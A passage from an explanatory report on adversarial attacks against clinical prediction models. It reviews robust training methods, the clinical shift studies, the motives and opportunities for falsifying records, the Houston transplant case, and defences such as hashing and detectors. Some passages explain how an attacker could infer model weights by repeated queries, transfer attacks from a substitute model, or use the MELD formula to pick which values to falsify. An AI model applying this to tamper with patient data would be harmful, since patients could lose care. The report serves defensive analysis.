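$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

W<sub>c</sub> is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change, as measured by c, needed to turn the records of one population into those of the other. If c is the squared L2 distance, a limit ρ of 0.0625 allows either a shift of 0.25 standard deviations in every patient's creatinine or a lactate error of 2.25 standard deviations, the size of the misplaced-decimal error, in about 1.2% of patients. Ordinary adversarial training lacks this flexibility because it applies the same limit to every patient.

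Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, connect this problem to adversarial training. They replace the limit ρ with a charge γ for changing a record, so that the attack on each patient becomes

$$\max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big\}.$$

Training on the resulting records gives an upper bound on the average loss for every population within a given distance. The efficient version requires a smooth loss, whose gradient can't change abruptly as the record changes. This excludes networks built from the common ReLU units, which have kinks, though smoother units can replace them. The efficient version also requires γ to be large enough for the penalty on changing a record to outweigh the curvature of the loss. The attack then has a single best answer, which gradient steps can find. A large γ keeps the changes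 small, so the method suits only small to moderate robustness.

The bound doesn't cover hospitals beyond the chosen distance, and some hospitals are beyond any finite distance. In the version that alters features but not outcomes, Sinha and colleagues treat records with different outcomes as infinitely far apart. A hospital where 12% of patients die is therefore infinitely far from one where 9% die, because changing lactate or blood pressure values can't make the recorded death rates match.

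That omission matters in practice. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks and found that models tended to lose more accuracy on a new population when the outcome rate changed more (correlation 0.71).

### What the clinical studies tested

In *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) report the closest clinical test of bounded perturbations under a distribution shift. They trained logistic regressions with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital. They transferred the models between men and women, and between patients above and below 60, rather than between hospitals.

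In a study by Yu and colleagues, a mortality model trained on men had an AUC of 0.799 on women after standard training and 0.828 after adversarial training. Most of the study's other comparisons also favoured adversarial training. But the baseline might have improved as much with the usual penalty on large weights, which Yu and colleagues had removed. Without it, the baseline was prone to overfitting because it had 714 features. Adversarial training supplies a similar penalty, and its weights resembled those of a model with a lasso-like penalty. It also helped when the training and test patients were all men, where there was no shift between the sexes.

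They also tried several weights for the attacked records and reported the best result for each comparison. They describe only training and test sets, so picking the weight this way probably inflated the results for adversarial training.

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests a different kind of robust optimisation on clinical data. The method gives more weight during training to whichever age, sex or ethnic group the model serves worst, rather than altering patient records within a budget. Pfohl and colleagues used records from 212,140 Stanford patients and two intensive-care databases. Standard training on everyone was rarely worse, and on the intensive-care data it did best for every group. They suggest that collecting more or better data on poorly served groups may be the only way to improve on standard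 training. They did not test how models perform when moved to a new hospital.

TableShift's health tasks don't hold out a hospital either. A well-tuned tree model for predicting intensive-care deaths lost 6.3 points of accuracy when tested on patients with a different type of insurance, and one for predicting readmission lost 5.9 points on patients admitted from a different source. The robust methods that Gardner and colleagues tested reweight patients or compare groups, and none trains against bounded changes to a record. On average, these methods narrowed the accuracy gap by lowering accuracy on patients like those in training rather than raising it on the new ones.

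*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between hospitals, using data on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases on three continents. Its method penalises a model if its average error differs between databases, which directly targets systematic changes such as a creatinine offset at one hospital, because the offset would shift the average error there. When predicting creatinine 24 hours ahead, the method lowered the squared error by around 1% at several new sites and by about 3% at a Chinese children's hospital. The gains were small, but at some sites a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match them.

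Londschien and colleagues describe the results of earlier large comparisons of methods of this kind as mixed or negative, including those in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022). *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a larger gain from training a network to ignore differences in hospital practice. At one held-out hospital, AUC rose by 2.3 points and calibration error fell by 29%. Neither this study nor the one by Londschien and colleagues used bounded perturbations, so their gains are not evidence for adversarial training.

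### Noise augmentation, range checks and recalibration

Noise augmentation adds fresh random errors to the training records in each epoch. In linear regression, noise with variance s² adds s²w² to the average squared error for a feature with weight w, so training shrinks the weight slightly. The next table compares squared errors for the earlier one-feature regression with a true weight of 0.5. The random error has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the attack has a budget of 0.25.

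| Training | Weight | Unaltered records | Random error | Worst-case change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.766 | 0.938 |
| Noise augmentation | 0.47 | 0.751 | 0.765 | 0.927 |
| Adversarial | 0.32 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.902 |

Under random error, adversarial training does worse than standard training because it shrinks the weight far more than is needed for this kind of error. Noise augmentation does slightly better than both. Neural networks can behave differently. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training improved calibration on photographs with noise or blur.

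Range checks catch many gross errors without changing the model. A rule that rejects impossible values would stop a creatinine of 221 or 0.03 mg/dL and a lactate of 50 mmol/L, but it would miss patient D's mistyped lactate of 0.5, which is a normal result. Comparing each result with the patient's previous one would catch a fall from 5.0 to 0.5 within an hour, and often a sample from the wrong patient, but it would also flag some real changes. For missing tests, a column that records the absence lets the model learn what a missing result usually means.

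Recalibration suits systematic changes. In a logistic regression, the low creatinine results lower every score by 0.125, so adding 0.125 to the intercept corrects the scores exactly. If the laboratory knows the offset, it can correct the results instead. Otherwise, the hospital has to estimate the new intercept from its own patients' outcomes. With 1,000 patients and a 9% death rate, the estimate has a standard error of at least 0.11, almost as large as the correction. A rise in the death rate from 9% to 14% is easier to correct because the intercept has to change by much more, roughly 0.5.

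If lactate predicts death differently at the new hospital, a new intercept isn't enough. The weights have to change too, which takes more local data. Londschien and colleagues found that using the external model unchanged was best with very few local patients, refitting it was best with more, and training a model only on local patients was best once there were enough of them. For creatinine at the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched the external model.

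## Who could alter clinical values, and would they do it this way?

Accidental errors push a prediction in the most harmful direction only some of the time. Someone who falsifies a record on purpose can choose the direction, which is the situation that adversarial training assumes. There seems to be no public record of an evasion attack on a deployed clinical model that reads tables, so the case for preparing for one depends on an argument about incentives and opportunity. That argument needs five things to be true of the same person:

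1. They gain from a changed prediction.
2. They can alter the values that the model reads.
3. A small change serves them better than an outright falsehood.
4. They can work out which changes move the prediction.
5. Nobody notices in time.

### Who gains from a changed prediction

The best evidence of a motive comes from medical billing. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) report that US insurers process billions of claims a year and typically run them through automated fraud detectors, which increasingly use machine learning. The billing codes on a claim determine how much the doctor or hospital is paid. Upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the one performed, is widespread, and the paper describes medical fraud as a $250 billion industry. An earlier preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*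 (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), cites findings that some doctors billed for the highest allowable amount more than 90% of the time.

Some of this behaviour changes the insurer's decision without any false statement. On its website, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It suggested billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

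Drug manufacturers and doctors could also have motives to alter data. If regulators accept a model's measurements as evidence that a drug works, its manufacturer could profit from altering the data collected after treatment. A doctor who is sure that a patient needs an opioid might add codes or phrases that lower the risk score an insurer uses to refuse prescriptions. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* likewise names drug companies and healthcare providers among those who might manipulate medical language models, but it does not extend the argument to tables of clinical values.

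Most of these motives don't match what the WiDS benchmark tests, which is making dying patients look healthier. Someone who wants an organ for a patient, or a higher payment, makes the patient look sicker. An insurer that wants to pay for less treatment might try to make patients look healthier, but few people would gain from an intensive-care team overlooking a dying patient unless they meant the patient harm.

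An intensive-care unit could, however, have a reason to inflate predicted deaths. Suppose a regulator compares the unit's deaths with the number a model predicts. The unit has 1,000 patients, each with a predicted risk of 9%, and 90 of them die, as predicted. Suppose staff then raise every patient's score by 0.45, the largest shift an L-infinity budget of 0.25 allowed for patient D. Each predicted risk rises to 13.4%, the model predicts 134 deaths, and the unit appears to have prevented a third of them. Small changes are enough because no patient has to cross a threshold, but staff would have to shift several values in the same direction for almost everyone.

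The WiDS results don't cover attacks in this direction. Such attacks may well be easier, as Sun and colleagues found with their intensive-care network.

### Who can change the values

An evasion attacker needs access only to the record used as the model's input, not to the model itself. In a hospital, different people control different parts of that record. A billing office chooses the codes on a claim but can't normally change a lactate result. Nurses enter blood pressures, but they have little to gain from an insurance payment.

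The person with the motive may therefore control only a few columns. If someone can alter only patient D's systolic pressure, a budget of 0.25 lowers the score by 0.1 instead of 0.45. The predicted risk falls from 57% to 54%, and the patient stays flagged. A perturbation set that allows changes to every laboratory value and vital sign represents someone with much wider access, such as a database administrator or an intruder in the hospital's network.

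Hospital software may make that wider access easier to get. In their 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that five suppliers of electronic health records held about half of the US market, that hundreds of others shared the rest, and that there was no universal way to authenticate data or verify that a message had arrived unchanged. Hospitals also update their systems slowly, so a weakness in old software can last for years. As recently as 2013, most hospitals used an edition of the diagnosis codes published in 1978. Some will have improved their systems since.

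The rest of the system can also hinder an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that researchers usually attack a model on its own, whereas a real attacker has to get past everything around it. In a hospital, an altered lactate value appears on the chart as well as in the model's input, and a clinician who sees it may order another test.

### A small change or an outright falsehood

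Anyone who can change a lactate from 2.6 to 3.1 mmol/L can usually change it to 5.8. Suppose an insurer pays for extra monitoring only if the model used for patient D flags the patient. Patient E is also 78 but has average laboratory values and blood pressure, including a lactate of 2.6, which gives a score of −1.4 and a risk of 20%. Raising lactate and creatinine and lowering blood pressure, each by the full 0.25 standard deviations, increases the risk to only 28%. Typing in a lactate of 5.8 increases it to 51%, and the model flags the patient.

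A real attacker often does not need to keep a change inconspicuous, as Kireev and colleagues argued for fraud. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* makes the same objection to adversarial research in general.

A criminal case in Houston involves very large changes to patients' donor acceptance criteria. These criteria include the age and weight of the deceased donors whose organs a patient can accept (Medical Xpress, 2024). In April 2024, the hospital group Memorial Hermann said that a doctor in its liver transplant programme had made the changes. Federal inspectors found improper changes in 12 of the 14 patients' records they reviewed, according to *New details emerge in Memorial Hermann transplant probe* (Becker's Hospital Review).

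In January 2026, a grand jury indicted the programme's surgical director, John Stevenson Bynon Jr., on five counts of making false statements. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas alleges in *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records* that his entries made patients functionally ineligible for a liver without their knowledge. The indictment covers five patients between March 2023 and March 2024, according to CBS News' *Renowned Houston surgeon allegedly faked records to block patients' liver transplants*. One was allegedly ineligible for about 149 days and another for about 69. Three of the five died, and two received livers at other hospitals.

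Bynon denies committing a crime. In a motion to dismiss the case, he acknowledges changing the criteria for the five patients but says that they weren't healthy enough for a transplant and that he kept them on the active list until they improved (ABC13, *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records*, 2026). He has been indicted and is presumed innocent unless a court convicts him.

*Doctor blocked patients from organ transplants by 'manipulating' donor criteria* (Law & Crime) repeats a newspaper report that one patient was listed as accepting a liver only from a toddler weighing 300 pounds. A simple domain constraint linking weight to age would reject that entry, so an attack of this kind on the WiDS benchmark would count as a failure. If the report is right, the real system accepted it. The changes to the criteria also didn't need to fool a predictive model, because acceptance criteria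 exclude donors directly. They made patients less likely to receive an organ, whereas someone trying to obtain one would exaggerate the patient's illness.

Other people have falsified clinical data outside patient care. *Florida doctor, staff members convicted of falsifying clinical trials* (Weaver, 2026) reports that a doctor and several employees of a research centre were convicted over trials of new drugs. If a developer had trained a model on such data, the falsification would have been closer to poisoning than to evasion.

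The table compares some of the real cases with published demonstrations.

| Case | Who acted | What changed | Size of change | Learned model | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US upcoding | Doctors and hospitals | Billing codes | One code replaced by another | Sometimes, in insurers' fraud detectors | Event |
| Houston liver waiting list | Transplant surgeon, who denies any crime | Donor acceptance criteria | Reportedly impossible combinations | Not needed | Event, with criminal charges |
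| Medical images, 2018 | Researchers | Pixels | Too small to see | Yes | Demonstration |
| Intensive-care series, 2018 | Researchers | About 27 of 912 entries | At most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Yes | Demonstration |

In both real cases, people replaced a value or code with whatever served their purpose, while the small, calculated changes come from researchers. Upcoding is the closest real activity to an attack on a learned model, but the benchmark's perturbation budget is too small to switch even one yes-or-no code. A limit on the number of codes changed would describe upcoding better.

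There is still a good case that small changes will become attractive. Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence of a similar practice, in which some doctors exaggerate how long they gave anaesthesia, which raises the payment. This alters a number rather than a category, and a modest exaggeration is hard to disprove.

Borderline cases are also easier to attack. Experts often disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, so a reviewer can't easily prove that someone altered a doubtful image. In a table, a small change can move a borderline patient's predicted risk from 45% to just above 50%. Under patient D's model, raising lactate by 0.5 mmol/L is enough. An attacker who can choose which patients' records to alter could pick only such cases.

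The choice between a small change and a large one also depends on the chance of getting caught. Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from detection from the attacker's gain. Suppose a successful falsification is worth $10,000 and getting caught costs $100,000. A large change that always works, with a 5% chance of detection, is worth $5,000 on average. A small change that works for one patient in five, with a 0.5% chance of detection, is worth $1,500. If better audits raise the chance of catching the large change to 10%, its average value drops to zero and the small change becomes the better choice.

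Finlayson and colleagues expect this kind of escalation. If an insurer required a model to confirm that a mole was cancerous before paying to remove it, fraudsters might first submit pictures of other people's moles. The insurer could then check that each image belonged to the right patient. Fraudsters would have a strong reason to make imperceptible changes to the patient's real image only after that check was in place. If fraud involving clinical tables escalates in the same way, protection against small changes will matter most after hospitals have made large falsifications difficult.

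### Working out which way to push

The most direct evidence against attackers using gradient-based methods comes from computer security, where attackers are common and well motivated. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) concludes that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. Its search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, found no real incident caused by adversarial examples or by anyone computing gradients.

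Finding no cases in a database of reported incidents is weak evidence on its own, because a successful small alteration might never be reported. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore also obtained data from a security company's working detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 samples lay close to the detector's decision boundary, so their classification was uncertain. Examining what attackers submit is a better test than relying on incident reports. No comparable collection of suspicious patient records seems to exist.

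*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to models that detect network intrusions. It says that outsiders can't see such a model's gradients or query it freely, and that the rules linking its features make an attack even harder. According to the paper, the most practical attack is to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model.

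Clinical models differ from intrusion detectors in that a clinician usually knows which direction is worse for each value. PGD lowers patient D's lactate and creatinine and raises the blood pressure, and any intensive-care nurse could have chosen the same changes. A nurse wouldn't know the model's exact weights, but under an L-infinity budget the worst change to a logistic regression depends only on the signs of those weights.

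Some clinical scores are also published formulas. Many transplant systems have ranked patients waiting for a liver by the MELD score, which estimates the severity of liver disease. In its original form, part of the score is 9.57 times the natural logarithm of creatinine in mg/dL, and a patient who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week is assigned a creatinine of 4.0. Raising a creatinine of 2.5 by 0.3, the amount in patient D's perturbation set, adds about 1.1 points, while falsely recording dialysis adds 4.5. Someone who wanted to move a patient up the list could use the formula to choose what to falsify, without computing a gradient, and would not need to keep the change small.

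A user can also test a model directly if it displays the predicted risk. With patient D's logistic regression, the user could work out the weights of all three mutable features in three trials by changing one value at a time and noting the new risk. A table with 186 features would take up to 186 trials, and a neural network would take more because the effect of one feature can depend on the others.

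An attacker with similar data could instead train a substitute model. In their 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues did this for three image classifiers, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. They ran 20 steps of PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.02 on an independently trained network of the same design, then gave the altered images to the target classifier.

| Task | Accuracy, no attack | Direct attack | Attack through a substitute |
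|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Collapsed lung | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Skin cancer | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

Even the least successful substitute attack cut accuracy by about 50 points. Medical image classifiers often use one of a few standard designs, which favoured the attacker. On WiDS, attacks crafted using a tabular foundation model also transferred to decision trees, but were less effective than direct attacks.

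Finding a useful direction is therefore probably the easiest condition to meet. Finding the worst combination of changes is harder when the model is a neural network, and robust accuracy measures accuracy only against the worst combination that an attack finds. Nobody seems to have tested how the WiDS networks respond to changes that a clinician would choose by intuition. Those changes could do much less damage than CAA, in which case the benchmark would overstate the danger from an unsophisticated insider.

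### Whether anyone would notice

Adversarial training makes an altered value less effective, whereas most other controls try to prevent or detect the alteration. Those controls have to deal with changes of any size, since an insider can change a value by more than half a standard deviation.

Access logs record who changed which value and when, and are most useful if someone reads them promptly. In Houston, the alleged changes to the five patients' records spanned a year. Software might have caught such changes sooner by counting how many recent donors each patient's criteria would have accepted and alerting a second doctor when the count was zero.

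Audits compare a sample of entries with the original evidence, such as a laboratory printout. Suppose an auditor checks 5% of records at random and always recognises an outright falsehood. Someone who falsifies 50 records has a 92% chance of being caught at least once. If the auditor recognises small changes only one time in ten, someone who makes small changes to 50 records has a 22% chance of being caught. An audit that compares each value with the analyser's stored result would do much better, because it can detect a change of any size.

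**Repeat tests** are also weak at catching small changes. A lactate of 2.6 in patient E's next sample casts strong doubt on a recorded 5.8 but not on a recorded 3.1, because lactate can easily vary by 0.5 between samples. Unlike the other controls, a repeat test can expose a false value even if someone tampered with the original sample.

**Hashes and signatures** can detect the smallest alteration. A hash is a short code that software computes from the data, and changing a single digit changes the code. Finlayson and colleagues propose storing a hash at the moment of measurement. If the analyser stores one for a lactate of 5.0 and the model later receives 4.5, the hash of 4.5 won't match. Someone who can replace the stored hash could hide the change, so a safer system would also sign it with a secret key.

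For laboratory results, this protection is stronger than adversarial training. It covers changes of every size and does not reduce predictive performance, because the model stays the same. But it needs secure storage and software that many hospitals may lack, and it protects a value only after the system captures it. If a nurse types in a false blood pressure, the system will sign the false number. The 2018 preprint describes a similar gap for images, in which a doctor sticks a specially designed patch on the camera lens, so the image is already altered when the camera hashes it.

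**Detection of altered records** means checking the data for signs of an attack. In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed (2021) used SHAP values, which divide a prediction into a contribution from each feature, much like the contribution column in patient D's table. They reasoned that an attack noticeably changes these contributions even if it barely changes the record. They then trained a small neural network to distinguish the contributions of genuine records from those of attacked ones.

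The main test of an attack called LAVA used a mortality model trained on the MIMIC-III intensive-care data. LAVA alters a few entries in a patient's history and avoids changes that an expert would easily spot. It cut the model's accuracy from 81% to 43%. A detector was 77% accurate at telling attacked records from genuine ones. On a second dataset, of 110,300 patients, the attack cut the accuracy of a model for high blood pressure from 73% to 44%, and the detector was 81% accurate.

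An accuracy of 77% isn't enough for routine screening if attacks are rare. Suppose the detector is right 77% of the time for both altered and unaltered records, and someone has altered one record in every 1,000. Among 100,000 records, it would find 77 of the 100 altered ones and raise about 23,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 300 would be real. The detector might still help an investigator decide which records to check first in a department already under suspicion.

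The detector also trained on examples of the same attack it was tested on. Watson and Al Moubayed built other versions that learn only from genuine records, and these worked against two attacks on chest X-rays. Nobody seems to have tested such a detector against PGD or CAA on a table like WiDS. LAVA works on discrete entries, so the 77% may not hold for small changes to laboratory values. An attacker who knew about the detector could also search for changes that keep the contributions looking normal.

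### When hospitals should act, and what regulators ask

Watson and Al Moubayed argue that it would be unethical to use a vulnerable model in patient care, even if an attack is unlikely. That standard would rule out almost every model, because researchers have found adversarial examples for virtually every type, including logistic regression. Finlayson and colleagues, however, warn that waiting for fully resistant models could do more harm than good if the models improve care, and that acting too early could commit hospitals to defences against the wrong threat. As of 2019, they had found no sophisticated adversarial attack in healthcare.

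They suggest that regulators extend the CLIA requirements for US laboratories to cover hashes and other protections against tampering. Hospitals would then have a reason to install these protections whether or not their models needed adversarial training.

Regulators can also punish falsification whether or not machine learning is involved. Changes like those made in the transplant database violate federal rules, according to *Former Memorial Hermann transplant leader charged with falsifying records* (Becker's Hospital Review). In February 2025, the national transplant network declared Memorial Hermann a member not in good standing, its most severe sanction.

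The US Food and Drug Administration's cybersecurity guidance for medical devices recommends controls such as authentication, integrity checks and event logs. These controls fit the documented cases better than a bounded perturbation set does, because they apply to changes of any size.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals with evasion more directly. It will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers will have to take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. The article sets no perturbation norm, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so a developer could use adversarial training but wouldn't have to. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a doctor who upcodes a claim or a surgeon who edits a waiting list normally has permission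 to use the system.
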